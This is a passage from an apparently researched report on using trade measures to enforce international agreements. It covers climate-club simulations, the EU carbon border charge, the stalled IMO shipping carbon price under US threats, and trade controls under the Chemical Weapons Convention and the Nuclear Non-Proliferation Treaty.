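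Participation falls at high carbon prices because the cost of joining grows much faster than the price, while the cost of being hit by a tariff does not increase. In the model, doubling the price doubles the emissions cut, and each additional tonne costs more to avoid than the last, so the total cost roughly quadruples. The cost of joining for the United States, $8.2 billion at a price of $25, would be about $33 billion at $50 and $131 billion at $100.

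Each country that refuses to join also makes it easier for the next to refuse, because a smaller club taxes less of an outsider's trade. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower when the club required a price of $100 than when it required $50.

Regions with clean economies and a lot of trade joined most often. Canada took part in 88 per cent of the 40 combinations that included a tariff, the European Union in 83 per cent and the United States in 70 per cent. China and Russia took part in 63 per cent, India in 53 per cent and South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, in 45 per cent.

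Regions would also disagree about the carbon price. If the global damage were $25 per tonne and the tariff were 5 per cent, South Africa would prefer a price of $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. But every region would prefer a weak club to none. Even South Africa would prefer a price of up to $18 to no agreement. This gives negotiators some room to compromise, although regions begin to drop out at prices above $34.

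The trade losses in the model are tiny compared with the gains. At a carbon price of $50 and a tariff of 6 per cent, with two regions still outside, the world gains $228 billion a year from the club, while the tariffs waste $0.7 billion. These results depend on the ban on retaliation. With a tariff of 2 per cent, the United States would gain $23 billion by forming a club on its own, because it could impose tariffs on every other country without facing any in return. If both the first country and the last gain by joining, the club is no longer hard to start. Lessmann and colleagues, who also ruled out retaliation, had found a similar result in 2009, with full cooperation at tariffs of 1.5 to 4 per cent.

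Nordhaus offers the results as an extended example, not a draft treaty. He warns that countries should tie a climate agreement to trade only if the benefits justify the danger to a trading system that took decades to build.

### A club whose targets can retaliate

In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) let non-members retaliate. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, uses data for 2014, and puts the global damage from carbon emissions at $156 per tonne. They used the environmental taxes each government already collects to estimate how much of this damage it takes into account. By this estimate, the European Union counts $53 per tonne, China $21, the United States $7 and Saudi Arabia almost nothing.

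The simulations begin with border taxes on the carbon in traded goods, the idea behind the EU's carbon border charge. If each government adopts the domestic carbon tax that suits it best, global emissions fall by 5.4 per cent. With the best possible border taxes added, they fall by 6.6 per cent. Under full cooperation, with a worldwide carbon price of $156, they would fall by 41 per cent. Border taxes therefore deliver only 3.4 per cent of the further reduction that full cooperation would bring.

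Farrokhi and Lashkaripour give three reasons why border taxes do little to cut emissions. The border tax in their model depends on the average emissions of a whole industry in the exporting country, so a firm that cleans up its factory pays the same tax. Most emissions also escape the tax, because industries whose trade is worth less than 15 per cent of their output produce over 80 per cent of industrial emissions. And when taxes reduce the demand for fossil fuel, its price falls and countries without a carbon tax burn more of it. Saudi emissions rise by 4.8 per cent when governments tax carbon only at home, and by 11.5 per cent when they add border taxes.

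They then simulated a club in which a few core countries move first. These countries adopt the agreed carbon price, trade freely with one another and impose on everyone else the trade taxes that benefit them most. These taxes are typically equivalent to about 17 per cent, much heavier than Nordhaus's tariffs. The other countries then decide whether to join on the same terms. Those that refuse impose the trade taxes that suit them best on the members, but keep their low carbon taxes and their existing tariffs on one another.

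Farrokhi and Lashkaripour worked in rounds. In each round, they added the countries that would gain by joining the club, then checked the rest again with the larger club. When the European Union and the United States form the core and start at a price of $53, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Turkey and a group of Eurasian countries join in the first round. Russia joins in the second, Japan and Mexico in the fourth, China in the fifth, and Australia and India in the sixth and last. Countries that trade heavily with the core join early, which increases the pressure on more distant ones.

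A higher agreed carbon price makes each member cut emissions more but leads some countries to stay out. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest price at which every country still joins, so that no one has to impose the threatened trade penalties and trade stays free. In their simulations, this was usually also the price that cut emissions most, because India and Indonesia are large emitters and were among the first to refuse if the price rose further.

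| Countries that start the club | Highest price that keeps every country in | Fall in global emissions | Share of the fall under a $156 global price |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The range of 33 to 68 per cent is not directly comparable with the 3.4 per cent for border taxes. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour measure the club's effect from the situation in 2014, but that of border taxes from the point where governments have already adopted the domestic carbon taxes that suit them. Measured from that later point, the club delivers about 22 to 63 per cent. It is still far more effective than border taxes, because it gets governments to tax all the carbon their economies use and not just the part that goes into exports.

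The simulations are weakest in how they treat the core countries. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour check that each core country is better off than it was before the club existed, but not that it would rather stay than leave. As in the ten-state game above, a country can gain from the club and still do better by leaving. The United States, which counts only $7 of damage per tonne, would have to keep its own carbon price at $53 or $89 despite any temptation to leave. The rounds also take no time, so the model leaves out any trade war the core would have to endure while the club was still small.

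### When sanctions break up a club

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, used the same 15 regions and the same range of damages and tariffs as Nordhaus, but they used a detailed model of world trade and did not assume a committed core of countries. They compared agreements without tariffs, agreements with tariffs, and agreements with tariffs where the targeted countries retaliate at the same rate.

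They first worked out the effect of retaliation for identical countries. As in the five-country game above, a country does better on trade in the larger camp. With 15 countries, tariffs therefore strengthen a club of nine or more, weaken a club of seven or fewer and make no difference to a club of eight, compared with an agreement without tariffs.

Simulations with real trade data show the same pattern. At a damage of $25 per tonne and a tariff of 2 per cent, any of the four largest economies would gain by forming a club alone if nobody retaliated. If others did retaliate, each would lose between about $10 billion (the United States) and about $30 billion (China). No country wants to form a club alone, so having no agreement is always a stable outcome.

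Retaliation does much less harm to a club that already includes everyone. Hagen and Schneider's results give the lowest tariff, in whole percentage points, at which a universal club holds together:

| Global damage per tonne | Without retaliation | With retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 1% | 1% |
| $25 | 2% | 3% |
| $50 | 5% | 6% |
| $100 | 10% | More than 10% |

A club that used tariffs was hard to build when outsiders retaliated, because it generally needed well over half of world output to hold together. Without tariffs, a smaller group could often cooperate. At a damage of $50, for example, countries with 32 per cent of world output formed a stable agreement. If they introduced tariffs and the outsiders retaliated, members would start to leave and the agreement would collapse. Tariffs helped an existing group to grow only when the damage was $12.50, or when it was $25 and the tariff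 was above 7 per cent.

The loss from such a collapse would be small, since the agreements that survived without tariffs reduced emissions by only 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. Their existence also depends on the model's assumption that goods from different countries are imperfect substitutes, which lets exporters pass part of their carbon costs on to foreign buyers. This makes carbon pricing more attractive than in Nordhaus's model, and Hagen and Schneider acknowledge that the assumption may exaggerate the effect.

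A partly successful club can also leave the world worse off. With a damage of $50, a 2 per cent tariff and retaliation, the largest stable club cut emissions by 5.8 per cent, but the world lost more from higher costs and distorted trade than it gained from lower emissions. By contrast, trade losses in Nordhaus's model are negligible.

Hagen and Schneider's *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection* reports that sanctions can succeed only if the club is already large when it introduces them and both Europe and the United States belong to it. In *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions* (2022), the same economists argue that trade measures can help keep members in a global club but can backfire on a small one.

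### Why the models disagree

Hagen and Schneider are more pessimistic than Nordhaus because they allow retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also allow it but are more optimistic. In their model, the European Union, with 26 per cent of world output, can start a club that eventually includes every country. The most important difference is probably that their starting countries cannot leave. In Hagen and Schneider's model, every member can reconsider, so a club has to be worth staying in at its present size.

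*The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs* (2016), an earlier simulation by Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford, fits this explanation. They modelled a group of countries that could impose carbon tariffs on outsiders, who could join, retaliate or do nothing. According to Hagen and Schneider, the tariffs could increase cooperation even under the threat of retaliation, but the study did not test whether members would stay in the group.

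A club can start to grow well before it contains most of the world economy, because countries trade much more with some partners than with others. If all countries were identical, none would gain on trade by joining a club that contained fewer than half of the others. But a country that does 60 per cent of its trade with the European Union and 40 per cent with everyone else would rather have a trade war with everyone else than with the EU, even if the EU is the club's only other member. This is why Turkey joins so early in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulation.

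But differences can also make a club harder to hold together, as in Eichner and Pethig's model above, where an embargo could fail or backfire and members were not always willing to impose it. Large countries can also be hard to coerce. Hagen and Schneider cite a 2017 study by Böhringer and Rutherford in which even a trade war could not credibly force the United States back into the Paris Agreement, because its power in world markets was too great.

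The size of the penalty explains much of the contrast between Eichner and Pethig's embargo and Nordhaus's tariff. In a simple model, a large importer's gain from pushing down foreign prices grows in proportion to its tariff, but the waste the tariff causes grows with the tariff's square. If the most profitable tariff is 10 per cent, the importer still gains at 15 per cent, breaks even at 20 and loses beyond that. Nordhaus's tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, as long as nobody retaliates, so the threat is credible. Members that impose an embargo give up all their gains from the trade it stops, so they need some other reason to impose it.

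The models also use different tests of whether an outcome will last. Nordhaus lets groups of regions switch sides together, whereas Hagen and Schneider test only whether a single region would switch alone. Under retaliation, a world without an agreement always passes the single-region test, because no region gains by joining first. It might fail the group test if several large regions could all gain by joining at once. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour start with the core already in place, which makes their procedure more likely to produce a large club. They also assume that leaving becomes more costly as the club grows, although they check that the final outcome is stable without this assumption.

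Simulations cannot show which of these tests fits real governments, because that depends on whether governments can coordinate. They could do so through a minimum participation clause, which would bring the club into force only once its members accounted for, say, 60 per cent of world output. Europe, the United States and China together accounted for about 59 per cent in 2011. The clause would work only if those three were willing to sign, and no tariff in these models can make them sign before the club exists.

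The models produce more similar results for a club that is already large. With or without retaliation, moderate tariffs can hold it together at a modest carbon price, but they become less effective as the price rises. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's best case, with the three largest economies committed from the start, the carbon price reaches $89, or 57 per cent of their estimate of the damage.

### Penalties and rewards

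Clubs can also attract members by rewarding them, and the simulations combine rewards with penalties. In Nordhaus's American example, most of the incentive comes from the profit from taxing outsiders. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulations, members abolish tariffs on one another, so a country that joins avoids the penalty and also gains better access to their markets.

The two kinds of reward change differently as the club grows. Profit from taxing outsiders is greatest for the first members and disappears when every country has joined, so it can help start a club but cannot keep a universal one together. It also depends on outsiders not retaliating. The benefit of free trade among members starts small and grows with the club, as does the penalty for staying out. Free trade therefore offers little to the first members but can make the club more attractive to later ones.

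Payments between countries could help at either stage, because a common carbon price would affect countries very unequally. Under Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's global price of $156, Africa would be 20.6 per cent better off and India 10.8 per cent, counting the climate benefits. The United States would be 1.3 per cent worse off and Indonesia 2.7 per cent. The winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off.

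Economists disagree about whether such payments would strengthen a club. Nordhaus leaves them out because they give members something else to fight over. Suppose three countries gain 300 from cooperating, share it equally, and can change the division by majority vote. Two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of the two a better deal, and any division can be overturned in the same way. Nordhaus blames part of Kyoto's instability on this problem, since its members had to divide a fixed number of emission permits. He would make an exception only for the poorest countries, which would not have to take on the club's obligations until their incomes rose.

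In Eichner and Pethig's model, by contrast, payments between members sometimes made the threat of an embargo credible. Both arguments can hold, because Nordhaus's example depends on members being able to reopen the division at any time. The Montreal Protocol's fund avoided much of this bargaining by using the United Nations' budget scale, so members had to negotiate the total but not every country's share. A climate club would need far larger payments, which would give members more reason to reopen the formula.

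## Carbon border charges and the shipping vote: trade pressure in practice

Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. This is the first large-scale charge of its kind. The simulations above suggest that border taxes do little to change other countries' policies. By contrast, US trade threats in October 2025 helped to stop a global carbon price on shipping in the week governments were due to adopt it.

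### How the EU charge works

Factories and power stations in the EU must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU gave heavy industry many of these permits free to keep it from moving abroad. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is gradually replacing the free permits. CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*.

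From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. For goods imported since then, they owe one certificate per tonne of carbon dioxide, less an allowance for the permits that EU producers still get free. The certificate price follows the auction price of EU permits. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026.

No importer has paid the carbon border charge yet. Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and importers must hand over the first ones by 30 September 2027. Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price* puts the penalty for missing certificates at €100 per tonne. Firms that import less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year are exempt, which excludes about 90 per cent of importers but only 1 per cent of the emissions.

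Importers can deduct a carbon price that the producer has paid at home. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that the EU recognises systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom, among others. The deduction covers only what the producer paid after free permits and refunds. The foreign scheme must also apply to goods sold at home, so a tax only on exports does not qualify.

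### One import

The European Fastener Distributor Association's *CBAM cost calculation in 2026* (2026) uses the example of a tonne of steel fasteners from Vietnam. The charge is

(emissions − benchmark × CBAM factor) × certificate price − carbon price paid at home.

The benchmark is based on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of EU producers. The CBAM factor is the share of the benchmark that EU producers still receive as free permits. It is 0.975 in 2026, falls to 0.515 in 2030 and reaches zero in 2034.

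The association assumes, purely for illustration, that making the tonne of fasteners emitted 2.13 tonnes of carbon dioxide and that the benchmark is 1.52. If Vietnam charges nothing for carbon, the importer owes, at the first-quarter price,

(2.13 − 1.52 × 0.975) × €75.36 = about €49.

With the same price and benchmark, the charge would be about €102 in 2030 and €161 in 2034.

An importer without verified emissions data has to use the EU's default value for Vietnam, which is 3.025 tonnes including a 10 per cent mark-up. The benchmark in that case is 1.364, and the charge comes to about €128. In March 2026 the association expected nearly all of that year's imports to face default values, because the EU had not yet accredited anyone to verify actual emissions.

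If the Vietnamese producer had paid its own government €10 for each of the 2.13 tonnes, the importer could deduct €21.30 and would owe the EU about €28. The total carbon cost would still be €49, but Vietnam would collect part of it. This revenue is the main incentive CBAM gives foreign governments.

### Why the charge is a weak lever

CBAM is a border adjustment, so the charge depends on the product, not on whether the exporting state has joined an agreement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) states the underlying principle that EU goods should never get better treatment than imports. A Vietnamese steelmaker with cleaner furnaces pays less even if its government does nothing about climate change, and the charge would stay the same if Vietnam left the Paris Agreement.

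The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) can be heavy for a single industry. IISD's *Navigating EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026) estimates it at €87 to €150 per tonne for Vietnamese flat-rolled steel at the 2026 default value. But CBAM covers only 0.7 per cent of Vietnam's exports. If the charge averaged 15 per cent of those goods' value, it would take about 0.1 per cent of Vietnam's export earnings. A club of countries that bought half of Vietnam's exports and taxed those purchases at 2 per cent would take 1 per cent of export earnings, nearly ten times as much.

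To earn the deduction and collect the carbon revenue on steel it exports to the EU, Vietnam would also have to price the carbon in steel it sells elsewhere. About a fifth of its steel exports go to the EU, so for each tonne sent there, it would have to price the carbon in at least four tonnes exported to other markets, as well as in the steel it sells at home. Its steelmakers would then face higher costs in markets where their competitors pay no carbon price.

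The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) reports modelling in which CBAM changes the combined GDP of the least developed countries by less than 0.01 per cent by 2035. This eases the worry that Europe will hurt poor countries, but it also means that most of their governments could ignore the charge at almost no cost.

### Carbon pricing abroad

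The European Commission calls CBAM a "catalyst" for carbon pricing. By its count, 95 jurisdictions had some 80 carbon taxes and trading systems in 2025, covering about 28 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. But this total includes many schemes that governments would have adopted anyway. Bown and Clausing note in *How Trade Cooperation by the United States, the European Union, and China* that China, for example, launched its national trading system in 2021. That was two years before CBAM reporting began. China extended the system to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, which fits the timing of CBAM better, but it had planned to include heavy industry from the start.

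Turkey is a stronger case. It supplied about 12 per cent of covered imports by weight between late 2023 and mid-2025, second only to Ukraine. It passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued binding rules for emissions trading in August 2026, according to Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026). CBAM was not its only reason, since Turkey is also a candidate for EU membership and has a net-zero target for 2053. But CBAM probably sped up these measures, as Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulations of a European club would suggest.

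The United Kingdom will introduce its own carbon border charge in January 2027, and Australia, Brazil, Canada and Taiwan are considering one. Each new charge increases the share of a country's exports that face one, so the pressure could grow even if no club forms.

The European Commission cites early evidence from a study of Indian steel exports by Vriz, Cojoianu, Fischer and Taschini, which covers the period before any payments were due. Firms with emissions near or below the EU average maintained their sales while raising prices by 2 to 3 per cent. High-emission firms' prices fell by around 9 per cent. This price difference rewards cleaner producers, but world emissions may not fall if dirtier firms sell more steel elsewhere.

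CBAM's clearest effect so far is on measurement. The share of imports reported with actual emissions rose from 8 per cent in late 2023 to 53 per cent in mid-2025. A climate club that set tariffs by product would need the same data.

### Complaints, exemptions and the G7's club

Developing countries have complained at UN climate conferences that CBAM makes no exception for them. *The CBAM Definitive Phase* (Delsuax, 2026) reports that some trading partners consider CBAM protectionist and warns of disputes and retaliation. Russia opened a WTO case against CBAM in May 2025, but the WTO has no working appeals court, so the case may never produce a final ruling.

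The EU has offered developing countries technical help and money for cleaner energy, but no exemption from CBAM. The United States got further in August 2025, when the Commission promised to work on "additional flexibilities" in CBAM after the United States raised concerns about its smaller firms. The promise was part of a trade deal in which the EU accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its goods. The Commission promised only to negotiate, not to grant a waiver, but poorer countries had asked for more favourable treatment and had not received even that.

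Goods from Iceland and Norway are exempt for a better reason, since both countries take part in the EU's carbon market. There is also pressure from inside the EU, where some policymakers want to suspend the charge on fertilisers to help farmers, according to Delsuax.

The G7 group of rich democracies set up a separate body, the Climate Club, which has avoided these quarrels because it penalises nobody. It began work in 2023 and has 45 members. In September 2025 it issued voluntary principles on leakage. Although it shares a name with Nordhaus's proposal, it has no minimum carbon price and no tariff on outsiders, so it gives free riders no reason to change.

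### A carbon price for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, came much closer to a binding global carbon price. In April 2025 its members approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), the framework would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping emissions.

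The draft sets two limits on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses, and both tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that misses the stricter limit has to buy "remedial units", at starting prices of $100 per tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 per tonne for emissions above the looser one.

Suppose a ship would emit 10,000 tonnes a year using fuel of average 2008 quality. In 2028 the two limits would be 17 and 4 per cent lower, which for this ship means 8,300 and 9,600 tonnes. If its emissions stayed the same, the charge would be $100 a tonne on the 1,300 tonnes between the limits and $380 a tonne on the 400 tonnes above the higher one. That comes to $282,000, or about $28 per tonne emitted. The money would go into a fund for cleaner shipping, with help for developing countries.

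The framework would become part of MARPOL, the pollution treaty that countries already enforce by detaining ships in their ports. A state could reject the new rules, but its ships would still have to comply with them in other countries' ports. The United States therefore could not avoid the carbon price by staying out, which gave it a strong reason to block the framework's adoption.

### The threats and the vote

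On 10 October 2025, a week before the vote, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation published a list of measures they were considering against states that supported the framework. The list included closing American ports to their ships, charging extra port fees, restricting visas for their crews, imposing penalties in government contracts and sanctioning officials. The threat was easy to believe, since on 14 October the United States began charging special port fees on Chinese ships in a separate dispute.

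On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. It needed only a simple majority, not the two-thirds required to adopt the framework. If five of the 57 had voted the other way, the motion would have failed. China, which had supported the draft in April, voted to adjourn. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large merchant fleets, abstained.

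The threats were probably decisive, though they cannot explain all 57 votes. Oil producers had opposed the framework from the beginning, and some other governments had doubts about its details or wanted more time. But port fees and crew visas matter a great deal to states that earn money by registering ships or supplying sailors, and only a few votes had to change. The threats also required little of the United States, which never had to carry them out.

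### From delay to a weaker text

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Members kept the draft unchanged at a meeting that spring but agreed to consider amendments. After more talks in September, observers estimated that at least two thirds of states supported a central system of pricing and collection, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026).

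They still did not get a vote. A working group in November failed to agree on a text, and some delegations argued that MARPOL's air-pollution rules could not include mandatory payments. The IMO then extended its regular meeting into 4 December, the day it had set aside for resuming the adjourned session. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) concluded that the IMO could not adopt the framework before 2027.

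The December meeting instead produced a compromise. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes a single emissions limit that would later split into two, with no date for the split and no agreed targets. Shipping companies that missed the limit could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and the return on that investment might let them profit from missing it.

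Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that the rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. The original framework is technically still under consideration, and talks are due to resume in April 2027.

If two thirds of states really supported central pricing, it is odd that they did not insist on a vote. Perhaps the estimate was too high, or included states that liked the principle but not the draft. Or supporters may have doubted that the others would still vote in favour if the United States repeated its threats.

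### Who gets to use the threat

An agreement enforced through trade is most vulnerable before it starts. In the five-country game with b = 3, the fourth country to join gains only 3, while the fifth gains 9. If an outside power threatened to penalize any country that joined by 4, the fourth would stay out and the agreement would stall. Once all five were in, the same threat would not persuade any of them to leave. The United States made its threats at the early stage, when they could do the most damage.

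The supporters had little to threaten in return. The framework's own penalty, detaining ships in port, would be available only after adoption. Governments could have promised to retaliate together if the United States punished any one of them, but that would have risked a trade war with the world's largest importer over the price of ship fuel.

Small Pacific island states had no such choice, because they have almost no trade to withhold. They had asked for a flat levy on all shipping emissions and already saw the framework as a compromise. Carbon Brief reports that Tuvalu's foreign minister now talks of going to the International Court of Justice.

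The EU's market is big enough to make steelmakers on other continents measure their emissions, yet even the EU made concessions on CBAM when the United States pressed it. Market power is therefore as useful for breaking up an agreement as for enforcing one. Breaking one up is easier, because it takes only enough defections to keep the agreement below its tipping point.

### Two proposals for stronger agreements

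*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz, 2024) proposes separate treaties for individual industries, each including rules on access to trade. Its example is aluminium, which causes about 2 per cent of global emissions. Members would replace the carbon anodes in their smelters with inert ones that do not release carbon dioxide, and would import aluminium only from one another. The three economists think unilateral measures such as CBAM, by contrast, may only invite retaliation. Under their proposal, rich members would also help poorer ones with the costs, as they do under the Montreal Protocol.

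Such a treaty would share the main advantages of the ban on trade in CFCs. Smelters that had paid for new anodes would want their governments to enforce it, and it would be easier to defend under trade law than a general tariff.

Aluminium is a harder case than CFCs. Inert anodes are not yet in wide commercial use, and they would not cut the emissions from generating the industry's electricity, which make up most of its total. China makes more than half of the world's aluminium and uses most of it at home. If China stayed out of an agreement, it would lose only some exports, while members would lose their largest potential supplier. A minimum participation clause would almost certainly have to require China's membership, which would give China a veto.

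The shipping framework was very close to what Barrett and colleagues recommend. It covered one industry, and ports would have enforced it under MARPOL, one of the two treaties they treat as models. But the American threats extended beyond shipping. An agreement's narrow scope limits only the threats its members can make, so its opponents can still make threats in other areas.

The second proposal relies on a much larger penalty. In *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026), Mavroidis and Tarr argue that border charges like CBAM are too weak to change policy abroad. They propose a club whose members would each commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with targets every five years. Members could use any policy that trade law permits, so a country would not need a carbon price to qualify.

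Non-members would face high and rising import tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive goods, and a surcharge of up to 10 per cent on nearly everything else they sold to members. Members that missed their targets would also face a rising tariff. Developing countries with low emissions could have until 2055 and might face lower tariffs. Those that joined could also get money from a fund if their emissions per person were low enough.

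Mavroidis and Tarr reject Nordhaus's idea of amending WTO rules, because the two amendments WTO members have passed each took about twenty years. They rely instead on the existing exceptions for environmental measures, and cite a panel ruling that limiting greenhouse gas emissions counts as conserving an exhaustible resource. Following the Shrimp–Turtle rulings, they also accept different policies that achieve the same result. They admit their plan raises unsettled legal questions but expect a panel to uphold it.

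The case looks reasonable for tariffs on steel or cement, where members would restrict their own emissions too. It is weaker for the general surcharge, which would also fall on goods such as shoes. But the surcharge provides much of the pressure that CBAM lacks. It may still not be enough, because reaching net zero is far more demanding than meeting the carbon prices in most of the simulations, and a 10 per cent tariff fell short at the highest price Nordhaus tried.

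Mavroidis and Tarr acknowledge that success may depend on the United States joining, or at least not taking countermeasures. The US government threatened port fees and visa restrictions over a charge on ship fuel, so it would hardly accept a 10 per cent surcharge on most of its exports. A club could try to start without the United States, but the founding members would need to be large and committed enough to withstand US retaliation from the first day.

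## Chemical and nuclear weapons: trade limits where security is at stake

A state that stays out of an ozone or climate agreement mostly saves money, and a large enough loss of trade can cancel the saving. Breaking a weapons agreement may bring a military advantage, or protection from a feared rival, and a state may accept much greater trade losses for that. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) note in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* that giving in can harm a state's security more than sanctions could hurt it. But trade limits have an advantage against weapons because they can cover the materials and equipment a state needs to build them.

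### Fear and delay

In the two-state game above, a state gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Suppose the two are rivals deciding whether to build a weapon, and that being the only one without it is worth −20 instead of 0. Building it still gains a state 2 if its rival is honest, but now gains it 21 if its rival is cheating. A government that sees a 20 per cent chance of cheating expects to gain

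0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 21 = 5.8

by building the weapon, compared with 1.8 in the original game. The penalty needed to deter it is about three times as large, purely because of fear. If inspections reduced the suspected chance of cheating to 2 per cent, the expected gain would fall to about 2.4. Inspections therefore catch cheats and also make honest states easier to keep in the agreement.

Restricting trade in the inputs to a weapon works differently from punishing a state for building one. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) distinguishes economic sanctions, which hurt a country's economy to make its government change policy, from strategic embargoes, which withhold particular goods to prevent or delay a military improvement.

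Suppose a weapon would be worth 20 to a government if it had one today, and each year of delay reduces that value by 10%. With imported equipment, the government could finish the weapon in two years at a cost of 4 now, so the project is worth 20 × 0.9² − 4 = 12.2. Without imports, the work takes nine years and costs 6, so the project is worth only 20 × 0.9⁹ − 6 = 1.7. To deter the project, a trade penalty would have to exceed 12.2 if the government can import the equipment, but only 1.7 if it can't.

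An embargo can also slow down a government that no penalty would persuade. But it fails if one capable supplier keeps selling, or once the government learns to make the goods itself. After a state has the weapon, suppliers have nothing left to withhold, and punishing the state is more dangerous.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and sets out three schedules of chemicals that could be used to make them, grouped by their value for weapons and their importance to industry. Each schedule has its own limits on trade with non-members.

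| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, mustard gas | Ban since April 1997 |
| 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Exports only with an end-use certificate at first; ban on imports and exports after 28 April 2000 |
| 3: large-scale commercial uses | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Exports only with an end-use certificate |

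The date of the Schedule 2 ban comes from the American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. An end-use certificate is a written assurance from the importing state. Under the treaty text published by Acts Online, it must give the type and quantity of the chemical, its uses, and the names and addresses of the users. The state must also promise that nobody will use the chemical for a banned purpose or pass it on to another country.

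The treaty required members to consider tougher limits on Schedule 3 chemicals after five years, but they have never agreed on a ban, which would have disrupted much ordinary trade. Members have also exempted products with low concentrations of Schedule 2 chemicals.

These trade limits are partly an embargo. In the 1980s Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients and equipment from Western companies, and used them against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. Several exporting countries responded in 1985 by forming the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on such exports. Its controls can apply to treaty members as well as outsiders, which fills a gap in the treaty's own trade limits.

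The limits also gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join the treaty. The clearest evidence comes from the United States, where the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the largest American producers, campaigned for ratification while many senators opposed it. The association warned that staying out could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

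The timing suggests that the prospect of being an outsider mattered. But the industry had helped to design the treaty's inspections and had supported a ban for years, partly to protect its reputation. The $600 million loss was the industry's own estimate, and amounted to only about 1 per cent of American chemical exports. It would have been trivial for the country as a whole, but it mattered because it would have fallen on a few companies that could lobby, much as the CFC ban mattered to DuPont. The United States had also already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so it gave up little by joining.

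The trade limits had less effect on governments that wanted to keep the option of chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still outside the treaty, which 193 states have joined. Syria stayed out for 16 years and joined in September 2013, after it had killed hundreds of people with sarin and the United States had threatened to bomb it.

Syria then used chemical weapons again as a member, including chlorine, which is not on any schedule because it is so common in industry. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 but did not recommend until late 2023 that states stop supplying it with certain chemicals and equipment. Routine inspections would not have caught this, and other methods are needed to catch a government that hides a plant or fills bombs with chlorine. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) directs inspectors to declared plants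 that handle Schedule 2 chemicals above set amounts, from 10 kilograms for the most dangerous to 10 tonnes for the least.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Some proposals for AI agreements copy this exchange by offering access to technology in return for restraint.

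The Non-Proliferation Treaty's trade rule is weaker than the Montreal Protocol's. Members may sell nuclear equipment to non-members as long as the IAEA can inspect what they sell. In its original form, the rule allowed a country to buy a reactor under inspection and run a secret or uninspected programme alongside it.

India exposed the weakness of supplier controls in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on a list of goods that they would sell only with safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the group added controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and required most buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. The inspection rule closed most of the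 gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since a state outside the treaty could no longer buy a reactor while keeping other plants uninspected.

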